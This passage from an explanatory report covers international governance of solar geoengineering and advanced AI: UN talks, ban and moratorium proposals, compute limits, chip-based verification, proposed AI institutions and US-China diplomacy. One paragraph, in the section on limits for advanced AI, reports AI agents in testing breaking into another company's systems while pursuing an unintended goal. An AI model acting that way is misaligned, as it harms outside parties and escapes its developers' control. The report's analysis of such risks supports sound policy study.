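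General international law also requires states to take care not to harm one another. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) describes an article by lawyers and scientists who argue that this duty includes precaution, as international courts have recently confirmed, and that precaution rules out developing solar geoengineering. This is a serious legal argument, but the courts' opinions were advisory and dealt with climate change generally, and no court has ruled on solar geoengineering.

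### The talks at the UN Environment Assembly

Switzerland has twice asked the United Nations Environment Assembly to take up geoengineering. The assembly meets in Nairobi about every two years. All UN members belong to it, and they normally adopt resolutions by consensus.

In March 2019 Switzerland and about ten other countries proposed that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) assess geoengineering technologies and how governments might control them. The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition. They argued that a second assessment was unnecessary because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, was already studying the subject. Some supporters suspected that the two countries, both among the largest oil producers, did not want restrictions. The draft also covered methods for removing carbon dioxide from the air, which gave the many governments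 already counting on those methods another reason to resist. Switzerland withdrew the proposal.

In February 2024 Switzerland tried again, proposing a group of experts to examine the risks and uses of solar geoengineering alone. This time much of the resistance came from governments that wanted something stronger. The African Group, supported by Colombia, Mexico and several Pacific islands, feared that an expert group would make the technology seem legitimate, and wanted the resolution to support non-use. The United States and Saudi Arabia were among those opposing wording that pointed towards a ban. Negotiators reduced the proposal to a collection of existing research but could not agree even on that, and Switzerland again withdrew its proposal.

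African environment ministers called in 2023 for a global mechanism to ensure the non-use of solar geoengineering. They have since repeated their opposition, according to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *African Ministers Call for a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*.

Nobody proposed a resolution when the assembly met in December 2025, but Hassan and Thompson (2025), in *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM*, found plenty of informal discussion. They work for a group that promotes public debate on the technology, and spoke mainly to campaigners, young people and officials. Many opposed using the technology but still wanted to learn about it. One told them, "Not talking about it doesn't stop it from being decided somewhere else." At the same meeting, governments failed for the first time to adopt the summary of UNEP's main scientific report, so conditions were poor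 for starting a negotiation on a much more disputed science.

UNEP's *Working Paper on Solar Radiation Modification*, published in May 2026, treats solar geoengineering as a matter for limited scientific inquiry, with transparency and globally coordinated oversight. It also found that solar geoengineering is not currently a viable response to climate change. UNEP's working papers do not commit any government, and SRM360, a website that covers the field, points out that they are preliminary and meant to encourage discussion.

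The main dispute in these talks in 2024 was between governments that wanted to prohibit solar geoengineering and governments that wanted to keep it available, not along the usual lines of great-power rivalry. A dispute between China and the United States was not necessary for the talks to fail.

### A non-use agreement

In January 2022 a group of academics published an open letter asking governments to promise never to deploy solar geoengineering. The letter also asked them to ban outdoor experiments, deny patents, refuse to fund its development and oppose it in international organisations. More than 600 academics now support the campaign, according to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026).

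Supporters argue that no body could ever control the world's temperature fairly, and that the appearance of an alternative to cutting emissions would weaken efforts to cut them. They also think research cannot settle the most important questions. Wolfgang Cramer, one of the scientists behind the article described by the University of Amsterdam, says that only full deployment could show how the particles would affect the climate and ecosystems, and by then people would already be living with the results. The article's proposal would still allow ordinary climate and atmospheric research.

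A ban would also spare rivals from having to agree on a temperature, and it would be easier to verify, because it is easier to detect a cooling fleet than to check that it is flying at the agreed rate. But the country that most wants cooling would lose the most from a ban. In the table above, that country is C, whose loss is 4 if nobody cools the planet and 0 if it breaks the agreement. Governments that agreed to a ban in 2026 might abandon it if a heatwave killed millions of people, and they would then be choosing in a hurry with little research to guide them.

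The campaigners could fairly reply that states face the same temptation with most arms control promises, and that a taboo gives them more to lose by giving in. A non-use agreement could work if the great powers feared one another's cooling programmes more than they wanted their own, but so far none of them has supported one.

### A moratorium with research

Others would forbid deployment for now but continue research. The Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of former political leaders and officials, recommended this in 2023. In 2024, the European Union's scientific advisers similarly advised an EU-wide moratorium on deployment, with strict ethical rules for research and a review of the evidence every five to ten years. *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (Erbach, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, discusses their opinion.

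A moratorium requires less of governments than a permanent ban, and it gives poorer countries time to develop their own expertise before anyone asks them to decide. That expertise would also help governments recognise a bad scheme. Deciding when to end the moratorium is difficult, because researchers and companies that have spent years on the technology will have reasons to think it is ready. Without agreed conditions for lifting the moratorium, that dispute is only postponed. The biodiversity decision has the same weakness.

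Both camps reject deployment now, but they disagree mostly about outdoor experiments and about funding research aimed at eventual use. An experiment that releases a few kilograms of sulphur dioxide does no measurable harm to the climate, so opponents object to what it may lead to. That concern is reasonable but difficult to write into a treaty, because the same measurements also help scientists understand volcanoes.

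### A dedicated governing body

A permanent body could decide whether to start, how much to cool and when to stop, and could compensate countries that were harmed. Weitzman's assembly is the most detailed version of this idea. Countries would pool control, as they would have under the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, although the body could license national fleets instead of owning one.

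Any serious deployment would need a body like this. The layer of particles would have to stay in place for decades, and the body would have to respond to each bad harvest without breaking up. It might also need to stop members from adding their own particles. If it worked by consensus, its members might never agree to start, or might be unable to change the amount of particles once they had started. Majority voting would avoid this, but a great power would be unlikely to accept being outvoted on its own climate.

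No government has proposed such a body, and creating one early might encourage people to use the technology. A more modest start would be an international centre that measures the stratosphere and publishes the results. It could operate whether governments later banned the technology or started a programme, and rivals would not have to give up much to join it.

### Companies and national programmes

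The research field is still small but growing quickly. UNEP's *Solar Radiation Modification* reports that funding rose from about $35 million in 2010–2014 to more than $110 million in 2020–2024. Most of the research takes place in a few rich countries.

Britain has the largest public research programme. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £56.8 million on climate cooling, including small outdoor experiments and research on governance. The British government says it has no plans to deploy the technology. Chinese scientists have run a modest state-funded programme since about 2015, mostly using computer models. The American government has paid for modelling and measurements of the stratosphere, but several states, including Tennessee and Florida, have banned geoengineering, partly because of false rumours that aircraft already spray the public with chemicals.

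The best-funded company is Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli firm that announced $60 million of new investment in October 2025. It is developing its own reflective particle and hopes to sell the technology to governments. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* (2026) reports that Stardust has published a voluntary code of conduct for its own work. A voluntary code is better than none, but Stardust can change it, and its investors make money only if somebody buys the product. Make Sunsets, a much smaller American company, sells "cooling credits" and releases sulphur dioxide from balloons. Mexico announced a ban in 2023 after the company launched balloons there without permission.

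Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people from six continents attended a private three-day summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026. The attendees were still deeply divided about money, governance and deployment. In *Weather sovereignty*, Kelkar (2026) thinks some companies could deploy solar geoengineering within a decade. The companies might build the equipment by then, but large-scale flights would need airfields, permits and a customer, so a government would almost certainly have to be involved.

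### Is it a poor weapon?

Some people expect solar geoengineering to be easier to keep out of rivalry than AI or biotechnology because it would make a poor weapon. The physical argument is strong. Winds spread the particles over much of the planet, so an attacker could not cool one country without also cooling its own neighbours, its allies and itself. The attacker also could not predict the damage. Lazard explains that nobody can precisely project the effects on regional rainfall, partly because the climate varies by chance. An attempt to cause drought in a rival's farmland might bring rain instead. The results would take months or years to appear, and the victim could watch the aircraft the whole time. Cloud seeding in Vietnam was far more targeted, but nobody could show that it had achieved much.

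Countries could also check on one another fairly easily. Satellites and research balloons can detect a large cloud of particles from outside the country that released it, so inspectors would not have to enter military bases or company laboratories. The trade-off between transparency and security, which badly damaged arms control in space and biology, would be mild. Observers could see how much a government was cooling the planet, though not what it intended.

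This makes a ban on hostile use relatively easy, and ENMOD has provided one since the 1970s. But the ban does not settle who controls the temperature. A government can gain power from a technology without attacking anyone with it, for example by choosing a temperature that suits its own farmers or by threatening to stop the cooling. Countries also want different temperatures. Russia might gain from some warming that would be disastrous for India, and a state worried about relative gains would ask whether a cooler world helped its rival more.

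Suspicion could cause disputes even if every government behaved well. If ten farming regions each have a one-in-ten chance of a severe drought in any year, independently of one another, the chance that at least one has a drought in the first year of a cooling programme is about 65%, even if the programme has no effect on rainfall. Scientists might need many years to separate the programme's effects from chance, and a government with hungry voters would not wait for them. The harm would come from an accusation that nobody could disprove, and the programme could provoke one almost as easily if it were useless as a weapon as if it were effective.

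Kelkar reports that Washington and Beijing are both starting to treat changes to the atmosphere as a question of national security, and that some American commentators speak of "weather sovereignty" and say the United States must not leave the technology to its rivals. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) offers four scenarios for 2036 that officials can use to test possible rules. The same think tank led two studies, funded by the British agency ARIA, of how decisions on deployment might go. ARIA reports in *Who decides?* (2026) that strategic competition and sovereignty tended to drive the negotiations more than concern for the climate, and that participants often overlooked the scientific experts. These studies cannot predict what real governments would do, but they do not support the idea that the subject is inherently technical.

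The low military value of solar geoengineering makes it easier for rivals to agree not to start, as they did with military bases in Antarctica. Running a programme together would be much harder. The Antarctic Treaty could freeze its members' territorial claims and leave them unresolved, but the members of a cooling programme would have to keep agreeing on a temperature for decades, whatever their other disputes. A dispute over Taiwan has already halted ordinary climate talks between the United States and China.

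## Proposals for international AI institutions

Other countries could monitor a fleet of aircraft used to cool the planet from outside, but AI is harder to monitor because developers train models in ordinary-looking data centres and the same model can be used in a hospital or an army headquarters. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a 2023 survey that mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions. Some of the proposed institutions would certify each country's rules for civilian AI. Others would limit the power of new systems and check that states comply, or allow only one international project to build the most capable systems.

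### Certifying countries

Robert Trager and eleven colleagues set out the certification plan in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an International AI Organization, which would work like this:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for civilian AI, such as testing powerful systems before release.
2. Each government writes the standards into its own law and appoints a regulator to enforce them on companies.
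3. The organisation audits the laws and the regulator, and decides whether to certify the country.
4. Members ban imports of goods made with AI in uncertified countries, and may also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

The organisation would certify countries because nobody can check every product. A customs officer cannot tell whether a carelessly built AI system helped design a washing machine. Certifying countries also protects secrets, since the auditors would study laws and question regulators and would not need to examine any company's model.

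Aviation and finance already have similar systems. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and the United States makes its own assessments. In 2021 American officials decided that Mexico's regulator fell short, so Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until 2023. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that fights money laundering, lists countries with weak controls, and banks become wary of doing business there.

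A trade ban gives countries more reason to join as the membership grows. Suppose a country exports $100 billion of goods made with AI each year and meeting the standards would cost it $15 billion. If members buy a tenth of those exports, staying out costs at most $10 billion, so the country has no financial reason to join. If they buy a fifth, staying out could cost $20 billion. The plan therefore needs several large economies at the start, and it would put much less pressure on the United States or China than on a small exporter.

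If only one of those two joined, the other would see the trade ban as economic warfare. Even if both joined, members might use certification to punish each other over unrelated disputes. The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 because of the invasion of Ukraine, which had little to do with Russian controls on money laundering. But it did not blacklist Russia, though Ukraine had asked it to, so the technical part of its work kept some independence.

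The plan leaves out military AI, as national laws often do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it covers, and that governments often do not publish their rules for those fields. Exempting military AI makes certification easier to accept, but a government could then avoid the rules by moving a risky project to its defence ministry, where auditors have no right to inspect it. Certification could still bring the substantial benefit of reducing accidents and crime, but governments would most want to exempt the systems powerful enough to frighten a rival.

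### An agreed limit on advanced AI

A more ambitious agreement would forbid anyone, including armed forces, to train AI systems above a certain level. Rivals might want this if they feared losing control of their own systems as well as falling behind. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the agents had a goal their developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them do so. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that more capable agents could be controlled.

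If both rivals took the danger from AI seriously, their position would be closer to the Stag Hunt than to the Prisoner's Dilemma. But a government that thinks its own engineers can handle the risk would still be tempted to go ahead alone.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes in some detail how a limit on compute, the computing power used to train a model, could work. One co-author founded PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to development of the most advanced AI. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. It is only a rough guide to danger, but officials can measure it before a model exists, whereas tests of a finished model may miss abilities that nobody thought to look for.

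Proposals often use 10²⁵ operations as a first threshold. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second that achieves 40% of that in practice would take 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 290,000 days, to reach it. With 2,900 such chips, it would take about 100 days.

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts the improvement in efficiency at around 400% a year, which means that an equally good model needs only a fifth of the compute a year later. At that rate, a developer could match the 2,900-chip model with 580 chips after one year and about 116 after two. Ball adds that many thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models because developers had found large gains in the later stages of training, which the rules did not count properly.

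Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly lower the limit on compute, using tests of what models can do with a given amount of it. This is sensible, but it gives the experts a great deal of power, because each revision could favour one state over another. A state with efficient methods and few chips would prefer a fixed limit on compute, while a state with many chips would prefer controls on methods.

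### Who would decide and respond

Several existing treaties offer models for a body to oversee AI, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a board of 35 countries, with 13 seats for those most advanced in nuclear technology and 22 filled by election. An AI agency could reserve seats for the United States and China in the same way. The START treaties on nuclear arms used a commission of American and Russian officials who decided everything by consensus. Such a commission suits two rivals better than a large board, but either side can block its decisions.

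All these arrangements are weak at punishing violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency can only report a violation to its members and the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection of another at 12 hours' notice, and the target has no right to refuse. Governments have feared this power more than they have benefited from it, since no member has ever used it.

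If the United States and China agreed to halt AI development, each would probably respond to a violation by resuming its own work. This threat can deter cheating only if violations are detected quickly. If an illegal training run takes 100 days, an annual inspection may come too late, and a state that has paused development for several years may not catch up before the other side can use its new system.

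A dispute outside an arms control treaty can stop its inspections, as happened with New START. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both said they would still observe the warhead limits, but neither could verify the other's compliance as well as before. By contrast, Wasil and colleagues note that the two countries settled their disputes under the first START treaty through diplomacy and the treaty's own commission.

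### Counting and locating chips

Compute is easier to track than most parts of AI because it depends on physical objects. A handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips. A treaty could require every chip to have a serial number and every owner to report when a chip is sold or moved. Inspectors would then check that every chip made could be found or was known to have been scrapped, much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium.

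Small accounting gaps would matter here too. Suppose the register lists five million chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them. The missing 50,000, if linked efficiently, would complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about six days. Errors should be smaller than in a plutonium plant, where material sticks to the pipes, because chips are separate objects. But companies sold millions of chips before any register existed, and a smuggler can carry a valuable load in a van.

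Satellites can find the largest data centres by their size, cooling equipment and power lines. They are much less useful for finding a site with 2,900 chips, which would draw roughly four megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary commercial building. Electricity records, customs data and informants might reveal some of these sites.

A trusted server can also help verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that returns within 10 milliseconds over fibre must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said in December 2025 that it had built optional software based on this idea.

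Al Ramiah and colleagues would go further and build limits into the chips. A chip might stop after a set number of operations until its owner obtained a new licence, or connect at high speed only to a fixed group of other chips, so that nobody could assemble a very large cluster. They admit these hardware changes are not ready for use. A country that imports its chips would also have to trust a foreign company not to switch them off in a war.

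### Checking what the chips were used for

Knowing where a chip is does not reveal whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out without giving the model away:

1. From time to time, each chip stores a digital fingerprint of the model it is working on. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the fingerprint.
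2. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run, including the data and saved copies of the model at each stage.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. The developer produces the training records that match.
5. A computer that both sides trust repeats short parts of the training and checks that the results agree with the records.

The inspectors would learn how much compute each run used and whether it broke the rules. The data and the model would stay on the trusted computer.

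How many chips inspectors must sample depends on the size of the violation. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 2,900 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors read 100 chips at random, they have about a 25% chance of picking at least one of the 2,900. If they read 1,000, the chance is about 95%. Sampling covers only declared chips, so it has to be combined with counting.

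Two chips doing the same calculation can produce slightly different results, so an honest developer might fail the test unless it allows some error, and a cheat might exploit that allowance. Developers also increasingly train models on the output of earlier versions, so running a model can be part of training a new one.

| Check | What it could show | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| **Satellite images and power records** | Large data centres | Usable now, but weak for small sites |
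| **Chip register** | Who should have each chip | Ordinary record-keeping, but no worldwide register exists |
| **Signal timing** | Roughly where a chip is | Software exists, but the owner has to install it |
| **Inspectors on site** | Which chips are present and how they are connected | Familiar from arms control, but intrusive |
| **Fingerprints and repeated training** | How much training took place | Research proposal, untested between rival states |
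| **Limits built into chips** | Little by themselves; they would prevent some violations | Mostly still on paper |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Some use features of the chips, while others use separate monitoring devices or people such as whistleblowers. They judged that states could eventually combine these approaches, but found that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the tools. A government could therefore begin counting chips and watching large sites soon after signing an agreement, but in 2026 it would be unable to verify much of what happened inside those sites.

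If the remaining methods worked, they would weaken Vaynman and Volpe's forecast about AI, because a device might reveal only the information needed to verify the treaty, as the missile sensor of the 1980s did. But someone would have to design and build the device, and each rival would suspect the other of hiding something in it.

### An international monopoly

A monopoly would give a single international body the sole right to build the most capable systems, while companies and governments continued to build less capable ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the idea is worth reconsidering because many scholars and officials favoured it for atomic energy in the 1940s. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis described a version called the Multinational AGI Consortium. Its members would run one highly secure laboratory, share the benefits, and forbid all other advanced AI development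 on their territory.

A monopoly needs less invasive monitoring than a limit with many licensed developers, because any large training run outside the joint laboratory would break the rules, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would still have to find hidden chips, and members would still have to decide what to do about a country that used them. Hausenloy and his co-authors deliberately do not address whether governments would agree to the scheme.

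Governments would first quarrel over how to allocate votes. Intelsat, an international organisation set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, gave votes in proportion to investment, and the American member began with about 61%. This arrangement made Intelsat attractive to the United States, but the Soviet Union stayed out and launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. An international AI monopoly could not work alongside such a rival. If every member had an equal vote, though, the United States would be handing its lead in AI to a body it could not control.

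Choosing a location for the laboratory would also be difficult. The Baruch Plan relied on the year or so that a country would need to turn a seized atomic plant into a serious arsenal. A government that seized an AI laboratory could use the finished model at once, or copy it and take the copy elsewhere. Encrypting the model and splitting it between several countries might delay this, but military leaders would be unlikely to rely on a delay of a few weeks.

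Military use would also be harder to leave out under a monopoly than under certification. Every army would be interested in the most capable system in the world, so members would have to decide whether any of them could use it for war, and the staff would have to enforce that decision on the governments that paid them. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a monopoly might erode national sovereignty. They conclude that it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly, verified limits or a non-proliferation system would be most feasible for AI.

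### Have great powers given up weapons they could not replace?

If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right that major powers have never clearly restricted the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute, a limit on advanced AI would have no clear precedent.

Most of the obvious counterexamples support them. The 1963 test ban stopped American, Soviet and British nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, but all three countries could continue testing underground. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles left both sides with missiles on ships and aircraft that could reach many of the same targets. The United States gave up biological weapons but not nuclear ones, and the Soviet Union kept both.

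The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a harder case. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles to two sites each, and later to one, although no other weapon could shoot down a missile in flight. Emery-Xu and colleagues could answer that these defences worked badly, or that each country could protect itself by threatening to retaliate. The United States left the treaty in 2002, when it wanted better defences.

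But if the threat of retaliation counts as a substitute, almost every weapon has one. Nuclear powers could then give up advanced military AI too, since they would still have their missiles. The claim is most convincing when "substitute" has a narrow meaning, but then the 1972 treaty is at least a partial exception. There are also very few cases to test it against.

A limit on training would still let states use less powerful models for many military jobs, such as guiding drones and sorting satellite images. The limit would be harder to maintain if generals believed that a more powerful system could disable an enemy's defences or find its submarines. Fear of such a system is one of the main reasons to want a limit, but it also gives states a reason to build the system first.

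### National rules first

Ball, who worked briefly on AI policy at the White House later in 2025, proposed starting domestically, with governments authorising private bodies to certify AI companies. Participation would be voluntary, and companies that met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several certifiers could compete, and the government could supervise them all. The rules would apply to a company as a whole, because a definition based on today's models soon goes out of date.

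A country can do this without waiting for its rivals, and it will learn things an international body would need to know. The certification plan also requires national rules, because without them there would be nothing to certify. The two approaches differ mainly in what should come first.

Competition between countries is the weakness of both national standards and Ball's certification scheme. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider national standards promising for governing the use of AI, but less workable when each government fears that strict rules will put it behind other countries. Ball's scheme includes safeguards to stop certifiers from competing by being lenient, but none to stop governments from doing the same, and it does not try to restrain a foreign army.

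### Deterrence in place of agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals may restrain one another without a treaty. If one state seemed close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage its work, first by spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing its data centres. Knowing this, no state would openly bid for dominance. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

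Deterrence through sabotage does not require an assembly, vote or ratification, and the means of sabotage already exist. But it is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence, in which states threaten to respond to an attack that everyone can see. A state using sabotage would have to strike first, based on its own judgement that a rival's research had gone too far, and the rival might have nuclear weapons. Bombing also cannot destroy a better training method, which can spread among many sites.

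Much of what an AI treaty would need would also be useful for deterrence. Without registers and agreed limits, a state that threatens to stop dangerous AI training would have to guess where it is happening, and its rival would have to guess which activities would provoke an attack.

### Too early or too late

All these plans face a problem of timing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, observed in 1980 that a new technology is easiest to control when nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and armies depend on the technology and resist change. Rules therefore tend to be weak if they are made early and have little effect if they are made late.

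In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. When they renewed the ban in 1907, Germany, France and Russia did not sign, and all three bombed from the air in the First World War. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came after five countries had the bomb, and it let all five keep it.

The UN's scientific panel describes the same difficulty for AI. It warns that governments need scientific evidence to make good rules but may not get clear evidence until it is too late to use it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

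This tendency is strong but has exceptions. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit came early and has lasted, though ground-based missiles made such weapons less necessary. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, began with modest cuts in harmful chemicals and let members tighten them by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone. It helped that industry was already developing replacements. An AI agreement could start with reporting and a high limit and become stricter later, but the great powers would have to accept in advance that others might outvote them.

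### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has so far chosen to advise and discuss. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts come from all regions, serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research. The panel cannot inspect laboratories or issue binding orders. The resolution that created them limits both bodies to non-military matters.

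The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July and a brief on the OpenAI incident in September. The brief suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is close to the subject the panel's mandate excludes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says the panel faces a delicate balance, because governments want assessments that suit political realities while scientists need freedom from political influence.

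The Global Dialogue on AI is a meeting for governments, companies, academics and campaigners. It first met for two days in Geneva in July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, in the chairs' summary, views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The next session is due to take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have to seek common understandings on priorities before a wider UN review that September.

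The American government let the resolution pass without a vote but soon turned against the project. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' attempts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel has no power to control AI, so the objection was mainly to what it might become. The panel can still work despite American opposition, but that opposition makes a binding UN agreement very unlikely for now.

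Governments discuss military AI at separate summits. In Seoul in 2024, officials adopted a "Blueprint for Action" that called for human control over nuclear weapons. Fortune (2024) reported that the blueprint was not legally binding and that China did not sign it. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China declined.

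### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed an organisation of its own in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Eight more signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members.

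SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's first 37 members. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran, but not the United States, India, Japan or any member of the European Union. SESEC notes that most of the 37 have limited technological capabilities. WAICO's priorities suit such members: training, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work.

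Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI. A council of all members will decide by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could carry a decision. China has no veto, but it is the host and by far the strongest member in AI. Contributions will follow the scale of the Universal Postal Union, one of Mitrany's models. Companies and individuals may also give money if the council approves.

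The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that WAICO could begin with three members and a quorum of two, which would make it little more than a bilateral arrangement. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November 2026. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify and described the organisation as still being set up, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

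Opinions differ about WAICO's purpose. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that China launched in 2023. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as a push to shape the rules outside the UN system. In an interview with CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 placed it among the parallel institutions that China has built under its own leadership.

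Poorer countries have good reasons to join WAICO, which offers them training and technology, whatever China hopes to gain. Over time, they may adopt Chinese technical standards, which would help Chinese companies and make it harder to agree on a common standard with the United States. WAICO's listed functions do not include inspections, so membership would not give Russia or Brazil the right to see what a Chinese laboratory was training.

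## American and Chinese talks on AI, and earlier attempts to isolate one issue

Neither the UN panel nor China's new organisation gives the United States and China a place to negotiate over AI. The two governments have instead talked directly, while each restricts what the other can buy and sell. They are trying to keep AI separate from their other disputes. The United States had already tried this compartmentalisation with China on climate change and with Russia on nuclear weapons, and both times another dispute interrupted the work.

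### The climate "oasis"

In September 2021 John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy, went to Tianjin to press China for faster cuts in emissions. The two countries were quarrelling over trade, Xinjiang and Taiwan, and Kerry wanted to keep climate talks separate from those disputes. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, told him by video link that the Americans hoped to make climate cooperation an "oasis", but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later turn to desert too. Wang said the United States would have to improve the rest of the relationship if it wanted China's help on the climate.

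Wang's warning clearly linked climate cooperation to the wider relationship, but China did not act on it immediately. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, the United States and China issued a joint declaration and promised to set up a working group.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. Three days after she arrived, China suspended the climate talks. It also cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. Kerry complained that suspending the climate talks punished the whole world, and poor countries most of all.

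Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to resume the climate talks when they met in Bali that November. Kerry went to Beijing in July 2023, and the two governments finally started the working group in November. The talks had stopped and restarted for reasons unrelated to the climate. American politics then did more lasting damage than the Taiwan crisis, because President Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement when he returned to office in January 2025.

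The interruption probably did little harm to the climate, since each country sets its own energy policy and missing a few months of meetings changes little. Cancelling the military talks was more worrying, because they were partly meant to prevent accidents at sea and in the air, and China ended them when an accident was most likely.

### The end of New START

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and they regularly exchanged data on their missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia refused to restart them after it invaded Ukraine.

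When President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, he accused the West of seeking Russia's strategic defeat, which made the treaty's fate depend on the war. He also said it was absurd for Americans to ask to inspect Russian bomber bases that Ukraine had just attacked with drones and, he claimed, Western help. This second objection is a version of the transparency-security trade-off. It was convenient for Putin but had some substance, because Ukrainian drones had hit the Engels air base two months earlier and an inspector there would have seen how the bombers were protected.

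Cold War critics said that rivals can agree on arms control only when relations are so good that they do not need it. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, thinks this is only partly true, because pursuing restraint can also improve relations. He notes that nuclear arms control was already precarious before the invasion, and partly blames domestic politics that punish leaders for compromising with foreign enemies.

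New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments never turned it into an agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in decades.

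When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep to a smaller, separate agreement from 1988 and continue notifying the United States of long-range missile launches. These notices reveal very little that satellites would not see, and they protect the sender by making it less likely that a test will be mistaken for an attack. This arrangement is the closest precedent for the channel on AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to create in 2026.

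### Geneva and Lima, 2024

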